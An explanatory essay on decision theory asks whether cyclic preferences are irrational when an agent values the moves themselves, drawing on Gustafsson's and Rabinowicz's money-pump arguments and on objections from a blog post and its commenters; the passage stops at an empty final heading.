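# Are cyclic preferences irrational if the process of moving is itself valued?

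## What are cyclic preferences, and what are preferences about?

A person has cyclic preferences if she prefers A to B and B to C, yet prefers C to A. Most decision theorists regard such preferences as irrational. Their most famous argument is the money pump, a series of offers that leads the person to pay for something she could have kept for free. How far this verdict holds depends on what A, B and C are. They may be things to have or places to be, but they may also include how the person acquires or reaches them.

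### Preference, indifference and transitivity

A preference is a comparison from someone's point of view. If Maria prefers tea to coffee, she ranks tea above coffee, but she may not like either much. Some economists identify a preference with a choice, or with a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead think a preference is a kind of judgement that explains the choice and is distinct from it.

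An agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if she finds A better than B, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if she finds them equally good. By definition, she cannot, in the same comparison, strictly prefer A to B and also strictly prefer B to A or be indifferent between them. Textbooks usually begin with weak preference (≽, "at least as good as") because the other two relations can be defined from it. The agent strictly prefers A to B if she finds A at least as good as B but does not find B at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other.

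Transitivity is a further, more contentious requirement. If an agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, the agent must also find A at least as good as C. Cyclic strict preferences violate this requirement. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, transitivity requires A ≽ C, but C ≻ A means, by definition, that the agent does not find A at least as good as C.

Transitivity can also fail without a full circle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. This is a cycle by that entry's definition, which requires only one of the preferences to be strict. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*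 (2022) concentrates on cycles in which every preference is strict, and "cyclic preferences" has that narrower sense here.

A person can have a sensible reason for each preference in a cycle, as Gustafsson shows with a second coffee drinker. Let A, B and C be cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she cannot taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. So she prefers A to B, and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A.

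Schumm built a similar case in 1987 from three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and she likes the two green balls equally and the two blue balls equally. She likewise prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In both cases, the deciding consideration changes from pair to pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences cautions that such examples make it credible that real people have cyclic preferences, but don't settle whether a fully rational person could, because the cycle may come from poor discrimination or some other human limitation.

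### Why no utility function fits a circle

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. In an ordinal utility function, the simplest kind, only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, then 100, 7 and 0.5 represent her preferences just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

For the circle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, the function would have to satisfy

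u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

"Greater than" is transitive for numbers, so u(A) would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible whatever numbers we choose. More generally, an ordinal utility function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the agent's weak preferences are transitive and complete. Her preferences are complete if she can compare every pair of options.

On its own this is a weak reason to call the person irrational, since she might ask why her preferences should fit a number line at all. In 1976 the philosopher Donald Davidson offered an answer by comparing preference with length. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what we were doing when we measured length in numbers, so we interpret the phrase in a way that makes it transitive. He thought we must treat "preferred to" the same way. The analogy is persuasive only to someone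 who already thinks of preference as a quantity to measure, and the coffee drinker's three comparisons make sense without any numbers.

The circle also causes a more practical problem when all three options are available at once. Suppose an agent may choose an option only if there is no available option that she prefers to it. The coffee drinker then may not choose any of the three cups. Gustafsson considers a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some rival both to it and to everything that she prefers it to. This rule permits all three cups, so it doesn't help her choose between them. Critics reply that indifference doesn't help either, and nobody thinks indifference irrational. But the cases are not quite alike, because an indifferent person can take any cup without passing over one she prefers, whereas the coffee drinker always leaves behind a cup that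 she prefers to the one she takes.

### States, trajectories and outcomes

So far A, B and C have been cups and boxes, with no explanation of what kinds of things people have preferences between. Economists commonly speak of bundles of goods. But whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so the label "wood" leaves out part of what she cares about. Philosophers more often speak of propositions, which describe what would be true if she got her way. A proposition can describe a single moment or a whole sequence of events, and that difference matters enough here to need a few terms.

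A *state* is how the world is at one time, regardless of how it came to be that way. An *end state* is the state the agent is in when a decision problem ends. A *transition* is a single move from one state to another, or the choice to stay put. A *trajectory*, or history, is a whole sequence of states and transitions. An *outcome* is whatever the preferences are defined over, which may be an end state or a trajectory.

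Suppose Ana is at home at seven. She walks along the river to a friend's flat, loses two games of chess, walks back, and is sitting in her own armchair at eleven. As an end state, the evening is "Ana is in her armchair at eleven". As a trajectory, it is the whole sequence of events. If she had sat in the armchair since seven, the description of the end state would be the same but the trajectory would be different. If outcomes are end states, both evenings have the same outcome, so Ana has nothing to choose between. If outcomes are trajectories, the two evenings are different outcomes, and she may well prefer the one with the walk.

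One could object that the end states differ, since the walk leaves Ana with tired legs and a memory of the river. Those traces are part of the state at eleven, because they are facts about how things are then. Getting them some other way would be just as good for someone who valued the evening only for its traces, but not for someone who valued the walk itself, whose preference is for a trajectory.

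Economists have long studied preferences about how things come about. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, used the term "process significance" for the idea that a person's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. The usual formal vocabulary allows for such preferences. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so if an agent cares about the route, the description must include it. Whether the standard theorems require outcomes to be end states is a separate question.

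The blogger nostalgebraist makes the choice of description explicit in *a confusion about preference orderings*. He draws states as letters and preferences as arrows between them, and stipulates that the letters contain everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no separate wishes about the order in which it passes through the states. To model an agent that does have such wishes, he would replace the letters with a larger set of items, such as "in A after following this particular route". These items are not states in the sense above, because they include a history.

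A commenter on the post goes further and argues that, strictly speaking, preferences should always be over complete histories of the world, past and future, and that anything coarser is a convenient approximation. Nostalgebraist objects that nobody faces a choice between two complete histories, and that he has no ready preferences about them. The commenter replies that people are indifferent to most of the detail. Histories that differ only in such detail can count as one outcome, which brings the theory back to the kind of choices people actually face. That seems right, but much then depends on which details the agent is indifferent to, and the route may or may not be one of them.

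### A circle of comparisons and a journey in a circle

People use the word "cycle" both for a circle of comparisons and for a wish to travel in a circle. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post separates the two. He objects to a circle of comparisons because it is self-contradictory. A person with such preferences, if asked outright whether she wants A, B or C, wants to change her answer as soon as she begins to give it. But he sees nothing inherently illogical in a traveller's wish to keep circling through Chicago, New York and San Francisco, in that order, for ever, though one may think it "silly and wasteful".

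He is right that the cases differ, because each of the traveller's wishes includes a starting point. In Chicago she wants to go to New York, in New York to San Francisco, and in San Francisco to Chicago. A preference for being in New York over being in Chicago doesn't depend on where she starts. It would lead her to pick New York whenever the choice was between those two, even if she were in Denver. The traveller may have no such preference. If asked in Denver which of the three cities she would like to be in, she may say that she doesn't mind, so long as she can keep moving.

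The traveler prefers flying from Chicago to New York over staying in Chicago, flying from New York to San Francisco over staying in New York, and flying from San Francisco to Chicago over staying in San Francisco. These three comparisons involve six different transitions, so we can represent her preferences numerically by giving each flight the value 1 and each stay the value 0. The coffee drinker's three comparisons involve only three items, and the last comparison leads back to the first item. She is also sitting still, so she has no journey to enjoy.

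A preference that changes with the date can also send someone back and forth. The commenter who favours complete histories imagines liking to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and paying a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. After a week he is wearing the same shirt as before and is two dollars poorer, but his preferences are not cyclic, because wearing a shirt on a Monday and wearing it on a Saturday are different things. They would be cyclic if, for the same weekday, he preferred red to green, green to yellow and yellow to red.

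Diagrams make this confusion easy because readers tend to take an arrow from A to C to mean both that the agent prefers C to A and that it will move from A to C. Nostalgebraist shows that preferences and moves can differ even without a cycle. Suppose an agent likes C best, then A, then B, and is now in A, where the only way to C is through B. An agent with any foresight will move to B, even though it likes B less than A. Its path therefore doesn't show which states it prefers, and a path that returns to its starting point doesn't prove that the agent's preferences are cyclic.

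A person who moves from A to C to B and back to A ends up where she began, minus whatever she paid on the way, but she may also have made three moves that she wanted for their own sake. Are cyclic preferences still irrational in someone who values moving itself? Or did she never have cyclic preferences, only a desire to move that a list of end states leaves out?

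## How does a money pump exploit cyclic preferences?

The case against cyclic preferences is easiest to follow with someone who doesn't value the moves themselves, such as a man swapping one employment contract for another. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., whose department head offers him a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in rank.

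The department head sees that he can charge for each of these preferences. Davidson and colleagues credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation and set the bribe at $25. In Gustafsson's retelling, the department head is a dean who charges $20 per switch, and the professor already holds contract A. The dean mentions that C pays a lot more, so the professor pays $20 to switch to C. The dean then points out that B is more prestigious than C for only a little less money, so the professor pays another $20 for B. But A is more prestigious than B, again for only a little less money, so he pays a third $20 to return to A. He has lost $60, and the dean can now offer him C again. If the professor's preferences never changed, 84 rounds would cost him more than the $5,000 that the job pays.

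This can happen even if Mr. S. understands every contract. Each swap gives him something he prefers to what he had, at a price he is willing to pay. Davidson and colleagues told the story mainly to make a different point, that he is stuck when all three jobs are on offer, as the coffee drinker was with her three cups. Gustafsson thinks it is unclear whether they also meant to show that he pays for something he could have kept for free. Later writers made that loss central to the argument. The term "money pump" goes back to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

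The story requires Mr. S.'s preferences to stay the same throughout. Davidson and colleagues said they would reconsider their verdict if they learned that he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices. Several philosophers, including Robert Nozick, have objected that a person must be free to revise his preferences. Gustafsson agrees that revising them is not irrational, but he doesn't think this defends cyclic preferences, because if Mr. S. has to give them up to keep his money, the argument against them has succeeded.

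### Why a preference should be worth paying for

The argument needs only one of the three payments. Suppose the professor can swap A for C and C for B for free, and pays only to get from B back to A. He still ends up with a worse version of what he had, which Gustafsson calls a *souring*. A souring is certainly worse than the original in one respect that the agent cares about, and otherwise the same. Here the souring of A, written A⁻, is the full professorship minus $20. The loss doesn't have to be money. Someone who doesn't care about having more money isn't irrational to give it away, so an exploiter would have to take something she does care about.

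The professor will pay to leave B only if he prefers A⁻ to B. He might prefer A to B but not A⁻ to B, because the price could cancel A's advantage. Gustafsson therefore assumes that if someone strictly prefers one option to another, they would still prefer it if it were made worse by some amount, however small. Without this assumption, an agent could keep all three cyclic preferences and escape the pump because she is unwilling to pay to act on any of them.

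But the margin might be smaller than any price an exploiter could charge. Suppose everything an agent cares about comes in whole units, such as cents or just noticeable differences in pleasure. If she prefers A to B by less than one unit, then after losing a unit from A she no longer prefers it to B. Gustafsson suggests that the exploiter could instead offer her a lottery that usually gives her A and occasionally gives her A⁻. If the chance of A⁻ is small enough, she should still prefer the lottery to B. She will then lose money only some of the time, but the exploiter risks nothing, and she gets nothing in return for her risk.

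The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* extends the worry to lotteries. Somebody has to run the lottery, and no physical process could produce a probability as small as one in Graham's number, an integer far too large to write out. When a commenter suggests that a one-in-a-billion lottery ticket would be small enough for practical purposes, the reply is that only the agent can decide what is small enough. That is fair, but the post also concedes that the agent gains little, since it is "almost indistinguishable" from an agent who is indifferent between A, B and C, although it would pick A over B every time and would happily trade around the cycle for free.

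Gustafsson has a partial answer, because he requires only that soured options be possibilities an agent could have preferences about, not that anyone could build the lottery. This leaves open whether a situation that no physical process could produce is possible in the sense the argument needs. Either way, the escape is available only to agents who care too little about the difference between their options to take even the slightest risk for it. This excludes the professor, who is weighing his rank against hundreds of dollars.

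### An agent who looks ahead

So far the professor has judged each offer as if it were the last. If he doesn't know that more offers are coming, his loss may show only that the dean knows more than he does, and anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader. For the loss to be a sign of irrationality, he must know the whole series of offers in advance. But the philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who knows this can act on it, and "need not act as if he wore blinders". Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) calls Schick's position the modern view.

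Backward induction makes the objection precise. The professor works out what he would do at the last choice he might face, then uses the answer to decide what to do earlier. The dean will offer him C for A, then B for C, and then A⁻ for B, and any refusal ends the dealing. If the professor held B, he would accept A⁻, because he prefers A⁻ to B. So when he holds C and the dean offers him B, he is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A⁻. He prefers C to A, so he presumably also prefers C to a worse version of A, and he refuses. The opening offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and ending up with C. He prefers C, so he makes that one swap, becomes an assistant professor and pays nothing.

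He prefers B to C, and the dean is willing to give him B for free. He declines only because he knows that once he had B, he would pay to get rid of it. His foresight saves him money, but he still can't use his options freely.

Rabinowicz argued that an agent who correctly predicts her own choices will never be pumped by a series of offers of this kind, however many options there are and however many times the offers go round. She knows what accepting the first offer will lead to and can always refuse it and keep what she has, so she accepts only if she prefers the result.

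### An exploiter who repeats his offers

The professor escapes because a refusal ends the dealing. Rabinowicz therefore imagined an exploiter who continues for three rounds even if the agent refuses. If she refuses an offer, he repeats it in the next round, and if she accepts, he makes the next offer in the cycle. Rabinowicz charged the agent for every trade, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, simplified the case so that she pays only on the trade back to A. She ends up with A if she never trades, C if she trades once, B if twice, and A⁻ if three times.

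In the last round she will accept whatever the exploiter offers, since she prefers it to what she holds and no more offers follow. If she traded in the opening round, she holds C in the middle round. Accepting B then leads to A⁻ in the last round, while refusing leads to B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts. If she refused in the opening round, she still holds A. Accepting C in the middle round then leads to B, while refusing leads to C. She prefers B to C, so she accepts.

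She can now work out that accepting in the first round will take her all the way to A⁻, while refusing will take her only as far as B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she trades three times and pays to get back what she had. Refusing now only leaves her one step behind on the circle, and she always prefers the option one step further on. Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with any number of options and rounds, provided the small payments never reverse her preferences.

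However, the pump works only if she trusts herself to choose rationally even after doing something irrational. In the opening round, she must predict what she would do after accepting and after refusing, and at least one of those choices may itself be a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the opening offer, she would foolishly refuse everything else and be left with C, but that if she refused it, she would choose sensibly from then on and get B. She prefers B to C, so she ought to refuse. Accepting would therefore be irrational, and the foolish refusals she predicted would come only after that mistake. Her expectations are consistent, she ends up with B, and the exploiter gets nothing.

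An agent who makes a single mistake can reasonably treat it as a lapse and go on trusting herself. Rabinowicz said something like this about short series of choices, where an agent who starts out confident in her own rationality may not see enough evidence to shake that confidence. But it's hard to see why rationality would require her to keep trusting herself, since someone who has just acted irrationally has some reason to think she may do so again.

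### The upfront money pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided this difficulty by reversing the order of the offers and having the dealings end when the professor accepts an offer, rather than when he refuses one. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20. If he declines, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, free of charge. If he declines that too, the dean will offer him C in exchange for A, also free. If he declines all three offers, he keeps A and all his money.

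Suppose the professor has turned down everything so far and the dean offers him C. He prefers C to A, so he would take it. If he declines the earlier offer of B, then, he will end up with C. He prefers B to C, so he would take B. This means that if he declines the still earlier request for $20, he will end up with B. He prefers A⁻ to B, so he pays the $20 and keeps the job he already had.

He is paying the dean to stop him from making a swap that he would otherwise choose to make. This looks absurd because he could say no three times and leave with A for free, but he knows that he won't refuse every swap.

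Every choice that backward induction recommends in this series ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such a decision problem *BI-terminating*, which lets them assume much less about the agent's trust in himself. They assume only that he is rational, and trusts himself to be rational, at the points he can reach without choosing irrationally.

They then argue by contradiction. Suppose the professor can rationally decline to pay the $20. Then he is still rational when the dean offers him B, and he still trusts himself. Suppose he can rationally decline B too. Then he expects to act rationally when the dean offers him C, which means taking it. But he prefers B to C, so declining B was not rational, and a rational professor who had declined to pay would end up with B. Since he prefers A⁻ to B, declining to pay was not rational either. The argument never assumes that he trusts himself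 after a mistake.

The same kind of proof fails against the agent who faces repeated offers. To show that refusing the first offer would be irrational for her, we must show that accepting it leads to A⁻. That requires her to keep choosing rationally after she accepts, but accepting may itself be the mistake that makes her unreliable.

Perhaps paying and declining are both irrational for the professor. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that we can suppose without contradiction that he pays rationally. He may well expect to end up with B if he declines, and given that expectation, paying gets him the better of the two results.

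The exploiter can also raise the price. Suppose the agent will always pay one cent more for the option she prefers, however much both options cost. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of offers that begins with a demand for $1,000,000.02 to keep A. If she declines, she can have B for a cent less, then C for a cent less again, and so on round the cycle until she can have C for a single cent. By the same reasoning as before, she pays the million dollars at the start. Few people's preferences would survive such large losses, but the argument only requires that she pay something for what she could have kept for free.

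Tom Dougherty proposed a pump in 2014 that doesn't use backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and can swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A, with a small charge for the last swap. She prefers to make each swap whatever she does about the others, so she makes all three and ends up with what she had, minus the charge. This pump doesn't require predictions about her later choices, but it applies to far fewer cases, because the goods must come in units and her preference for another unit must not depend on how many she already has. It wouldn't work on the professor, who can hold only one job. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also point out that making one swap might affect how she chooses later, in which case she can't treat the three swaps as independent.

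### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson extends the upfront pump to a circle of any length by adding more offers, and lists six premises on which the resulting argument rests:

- The agent uses backward induction, at least at the points she can reach without having made an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free by turning down every offer. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Unexploitability.
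- Whoever prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, so that there is a price she would pay for it. This is the premise about continuity of preference.
- What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. This is separability, and it excludes any regard for what she could have had if she had chosen differently earlier.
- Someone could actually face this series of offers, with these outcomes attached to it.
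- Rationality is not a matter of luck. If a set of preferences would force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational to have those preferences in any situation.

Gustafsson counts a payment as a sign of irrationality only when the agent could have kept for free what she paid for. A broader principle, on which an agent is irrational whenever she ends up with less than she could have had, would condemn people whose preferences are in order. An agent might receive an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little to the money she already holds. She may stop whenever she likes, but if she accepts every offer, she has to hand everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by going on a little longer. She always forgoes a sure gain, even though she only wants more money, but she can still avoid paying for what she could have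 kept for free.

He also grants that the argument assumes the decision problem is possible, which it may not be, because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order the pump requires. A contract is much the same after a day of swapping as it was before, but if the agent also cares about how she came to hold it, the exploiter may be unable to give her back exactly what she had.

Given the premise about luck, the argument doesn't depend on whether people with cyclic preferences will actually be exploited. It doesn't matter that most people will never meet anyone like the dean, that competition between exploiters might bring the price down to almost nothing, or that cyclic preferences might sometimes have good effects, as the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested in 2011. Hal Arkes and colleagues reported in 2016 that people don't let others pump money out of them indefinitely. But someone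 who changes her preferences after a few losses seems to have learned the argument's lesson, and Gustafsson remarks that it would be more worrying for the argument if otherwise rational people did let the losses continue.

Paying the $20 isn't the alleged fault either, since it is sensible given what the professor expects of himself. Some critics defend him on this basis, saying that he never really had the option of keeping A for free because he couldn't make his later self turn down B and C. Gustafsson replies that only the professor's own cyclic preferences prevent this. Nobody is forcing him to take B, and if he didn't prefer B to C and C to A, he could keep his job.

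Rabinowicz did much to show that foresight doesn't protect cyclic agents, but he doubts that their losses prove them irrational. He compares the agent at different times to members of a family who own things in common but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while the husband prefers Z to Y. A trader can get the wife to swap X for Y, the husband to swap Y for Z, and the wife to swap Z back for X, and charge for each swap. The family loses money although neither of them has cyclic preferences or does anything irrational. They would do better to coordinate, but Rabinowicz doesn't think rationality requires it of either one. He sees self-control over time in much the same way.

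But unlike the husband and wife, who want different things, the professor wants the same things all afternoon, as Rabinowicz acknowledges. Gustafsson gives this difference more weight, arguing that an agent whose preferences never change, and who knows what she has already chosen, should have no trouble coordinating with herself. If she still ends up paying for what she could have kept, disagreement can't be the explanation. This seems a good answer to the comparison with the family, but it is less effective against another of Rabinowicz's points, that we should judge preferences by the grounds for them as well as by their consequences. The professor has a reason for each of his three comparisons, and he can't tell from losing $20 which of those reasons is bad.

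## Where does the argument assume that only end states matter?

The professor's $60 is a loss only if the three swaps gave him nothing in return. He ended up with the contract he started with, and the money-pump argument leaves out anything else he may have gained along the way. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, doesn't require this omission.

### What the theorems leave open

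In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived a utility function from a short list of conditions on preferences between lotteries. In Gustafsson's notation, Ω is the set of possible final outcomes, and p_X(o) is the probability that a prospect X leads to the outcome o. According to expected utility theory, there is a function u such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

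Σ u(o) p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) p_Y(o),

where both sums run over all the outcomes in Ω. Transitivity is one of the conditions from which the formula follows.

None of this restricts what Ω may contain. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a page from a university teaching site, says that outcomes "could be anything", including amounts of money, goods and events. Davidson and colleagues, who invented Mr. S., listed "events, acts, objects, or goals" among the things people value. Swapping one contract for another is an act, so it would qualify. Gustafsson's final outcomes also need not be the last thing that happens. Ana's evening with the walk and her evening in the armchair can therefore be two members of Ω with different utilities.

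The assumption that only end states matter comes in when someone applies the theory and decides what A, B and C stand for. In Mr. S.'s case, A stands for "full professor at $5,000". Anyone who uses A both for the job Mr. S. starts with and for the job he gets back after three swaps has assumed that he doesn't care about the swaps. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about Gustafsson's book, gives the example of someone who pays to be moved from city to city and back to the first, a thousand times over. She may want a "trajectory between cities" rather than a location, in which case labelling her options by city leaves out what she is buying and makes her seem to pay for nothing. The post concedes that a sufficiently clever exploiter might find out what she wants and design his offers around that.

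### A free circle and a descending spiral

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist first assumes that the agent values only states. He draws an arrow from each state to the one the agent prefers, forming a circle from A to B to C and back to A. Suppose the agent follows the arrows all the way round for free. All that matters to it is that it is in A, whether it has just started or has gone round 10,000 times. By its own standards, nothing good or bad has happened, so a round trip is worth nothing to it and any price for one is too high.

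The harm appears only when the moves cost something. If the agent cares about money and each move costs a dollar, "A" no longer fully describes its situation, so the state has to include the money. The agent starts in A with $10, moves to B with $9, then to C with $8, and returns to A with $7. It prefers each stage to the one before, but it also prefers A with $10 to A with $7. If it could create the missing three dollars from nothing, it would be back where it began, and the cycle would be as harmless as one with free moves. Because it can't, it is left with $7 and wishes it had stayed put. Nostalgebraist concludes that anything wrong with cyclic preferences in a particular case must depend on facts about the world outside the agent, such as the fact that spent money doesn't come back.

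He is right that the harm depends on this fact. But including the money in the state doesn't remove the cycle. The agent now prefers A with $7 to C with $8, C with $8 to B with $9, B with $9 to A with $10, and A with $10 to A with $7. It also doesn't help much that the harm is contingent, because Gustafsson's premise about luck requires only that the situation be possible, and a world in which spent money stays spent is certainly possible.

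The spiral shows the dollars the agent loses but not the moves it makes. If the agent likes moving, the last A comes with three fewer dollars and three more moves than the first, and whether it is worse depends on how much the agent values those moves. The agent's remaining money is part of the end state, but its moves are in the past, so we can record them only by describing the trajectory.

### Preferring a state and being able to reach it

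A planner may pass through a worse state to reach a better one. Suppose a woman can exchange her small flat (A) for a house (C) only by spending a month on a friend's sofa (B), which she likes less than the flat. In nostalgebraist's notation, a solid arrow marks a preference that the agent can act on directly and a dashed arrow marks one that it can't, so the arrow from the flat to the house is dashed.

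Nostalgebraist considers two ways of reading such diagrams. The arrows may show which of two states the agent would pick if it could simply have either. An agent with a plan will then sometimes move against them. Or the arrows may show which way the agent will go after considering every available route, in which case the arrow between the flat and the sofa must be reversed. He favours the first reading because, on the second, the woman would begin to "prefer" the sofa as soon as she thought of her plan. That confuses what she wants with what she is willing to put up with to get it.

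The mathematics of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, uses four separate functions. A reward function gives the worth of each state, a transition function gives the possible moves, a value function gives the worth of a state based on what it can lead to, and a policy gives the agent's choices. But because a reward function assigns numbers to states, it can't represent a preference cycle, and nostalgebraist observes that this mathematics assumes consistent preferences.

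A commenter on his post objects that the agent might care about the arrows, the moves between states, rather than the states themselves. Such an agent would stay in the flat if the badness of moving to the sofa outweighed the goodness of moving to the house. It might also happily follow the spiral downwards forever, because it adds up what it gets from each move. For an agent that values only states, the total depends on where it ends up. The commenter thinks money-pump arguments are meant to get from an agent that values moves to one that values only states. If so, they can't start by assuming that the agent values only states.

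### What the pump needs besides the cycle

The commenter who favours complete histories, fbacus, lists several assumptions the argument makes besides the cycle. There must be a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to the option before it. Her preferences must also be coarse enough that we can describe her as trading one thing for another, and that her past trades don't affect what she wants next. The first assumption is the continuity premise, and the others are about the route.

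The argument requires that when the agent gets A back, it is the same A apart from the payment. Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability forbids her only from paying for a souring, an outcome that is worse in one respect and otherwise the same. Suppose a woman pawns her wedding ring and later buys it back for $20 more than she received. It is the same piece of gold, but she may feel that a ring she once pawned is a different thing to own. The difference can also be welcome. If Ana pays a dollar for a ferry during her evening out and then comes home, her evening is not a soured version of one spent in her armchair. The principle as it stands applies to neither case.

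The argument also requires that trading have no value of its own, since only then does a comparison of two contracts settle whether to swap one for the other. The professor is supposed to swap contract A for contract C because he prefers C. But if he hates paperwork, he may prefer C and still refuse the swap, in which case the pump never starts. He may also swap between two contracts he likes equally, or even accept a slightly worse one, because he loves bargaining.

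The argument also assumes that earlier trades don't affect later preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz stipulate that an agent who has exchanged A for C will still prefer B to C. Gustafsson answers people who would revise their preferences to escape, but an agent can violate the stipulation without revising anything. Suppose she enjoys one swap in an afternoon but finds a second tedious. After swapping A for C, she turns down B, although she would have accepted B if she had started the afternoon with C. Her preferences about how an afternoon should go have not changed.

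Finally, the outcomes must be able to occur in the order the pump requires, an assumption Gustafsson himself calls "substantial". The simplest exception is an outcome whose description includes its own past. If A is "living in the house I have never left", nobody can sell A back to someone who has moved out.

Gustafsson's own example comes from population ethics. In the Mere Addition Paradox, A is a large population of people with excellent lives. A+ is the same population plus a great many people whose lives are only just worth living. Z contains the same people as A+, all with lives that are barely worth living but slightly better than the worst lives in A+. Many people prefer A to Z, Z to A+, and A+ to A. Suppose that nobody could have come into existence through any causal history other than her actual one. A money pump built from these preferences would then have to bring the extra people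 into existence by different routes in different branches, so they wouldn't be the same people. Gustafsson rejects the supposition because it is implausible that a person could die in only one possible way, and he thinks we should treat beginnings and ends alike. This seems a fair answer to a doctrine about personal identity, but it doesn't address the house example, where the agent simply cares about never having left.

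The upfront pump assumes less than the standard one, because the professor makes at most one swap and the dean never has to give A back. But the professor must still prefer paying to keep A over swapping A for B, swapping A for B over swapping A for C, and swapping A for C over keeping A for free. His preferences between the three contracts imply these preferences only if the act of swapping makes a contract neither better nor worse for him. The traveller who only wants to keep moving would refuse to pay, because paying would mean giving up her chance to move.

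### Does the pump catch only agents who cannot plan?

Nostalgebraist's second objection would apply even to someone who cares only about end states. He claims that the pump requires an agent who is "kind of stupid", because it can't plan. Such an agent would do badly even without cyclic preferences. For example, it would never get the house, because it would never leave the flat for the sofa. An agent who can plan sees that following the arrows leads to A with $7, and does something else.

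This is true of the professor who treats every offer as the last, but some kinds of planning don't help. Gustafsson considers an agent who looks at everything she could end up with, picks an acceptable result and pursues it, without asking whether she will keep to her plan. Suppose she uses the permissive rule that allowed the coffee drinker any of her three cups. At the start of the standard pump, the rule excludes A⁻, because she prefers A to A⁻, and A⁻ beats only B, which A also beats. The rule permits B, so she may plan to make two swaps and stop there. But once she holds B, she can no longer get A, and the only alternative is A⁻, which she prefers to B, so she pays.

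A planner who predicts her own later choices stops at C and pays nothing, as we saw with the professor. But in the upfront pump she pays at once, because she can see what she would do if she didn't. Nostalgebraist's objection doesn't cover this case. In a footnote he suggests that a cycle may make it impossible to say what a planning procedure should aim at, and that this may be the real reason to avoid cyclic preferences. That is a serious worry when three options are available at once. Backward induction avoids it in the upfront pump, because the agent only has to compare two results at each choice, and she has a clear preference between any two.

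One of the commenters tries to show how hard it is to money-pump someone with foresight. A customer in a pizzeria cares only about which pizza she eats and how much money she leaves with, so the example openly assumes that only end states matter. She prefers pizza B to A, C to B, and A to C. She orders A, and the waiter offers to change her order for $1, repeating the offer a known number of times. The commenter thinks she will refuse until the last offer and then switch, so she pays only once.

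That seems wrong if the waiter, like the persistent exploiter Rabinowicz described, always offers her the next pizza in the cycle after the one she has. Suppose he will make two offers. If she refuses B the first time, she will accept it the second time. If she accepts B the first time, she will then swap it for C. She prefers C to B, so she accepts both offers if the extra dollar doesn't change that preference. Given three offers, she accepts all of them and eats the pizza she first ordered, $3 poorer.

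In another version of the story, the waiter rolls a die. If he rolls a six, the customer may change her order for $1, and he rolls again. If he rolls anything else, he makes the pizza. Each change she makes has a five-in-six chance of being the last, so she accepts every time he rolls a six. She has a 1 in 216 chance of making three changes and returning to her original order, having paid $3.

A different commenter imagines an agent who doesn't know what offers may follow. She holds a voucher that will give her A later, and she cares about the voucher only for what it will bring her. Someone offers to exchange it for a voucher for B, which she prefers, for a tiny sum. The commenter can't see how planning ahead could give her a reason to refuse. If she is money-pumped in this way, it may only be because the trader knew more than she did. But the example is useful because people don't enjoy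 vouchers for their own sake, so it excludes any value the route might have.

The planner who escapes all these pumps chooses a plan and keeps to it, even when she would rather do something else. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an internet forum, describes an agent who looks at everything she could end up with, chooses a result in which nobody has pumped her, and refuses any trade that would take her elsewhere. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit such an agent, but he argues that rationality doesn't require her to be so resolute. She also violates separability, because she lets options she can no longer reach guide her choice.

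So nostalgebraist's claim is too strong unless planning includes sticking to the plan. Planning and valuing the route are also separate defences, because the resolute customer may care only about pizza and money, and someone who loves to travel may never plan beyond the next flight.

### Whole histories as outcomes

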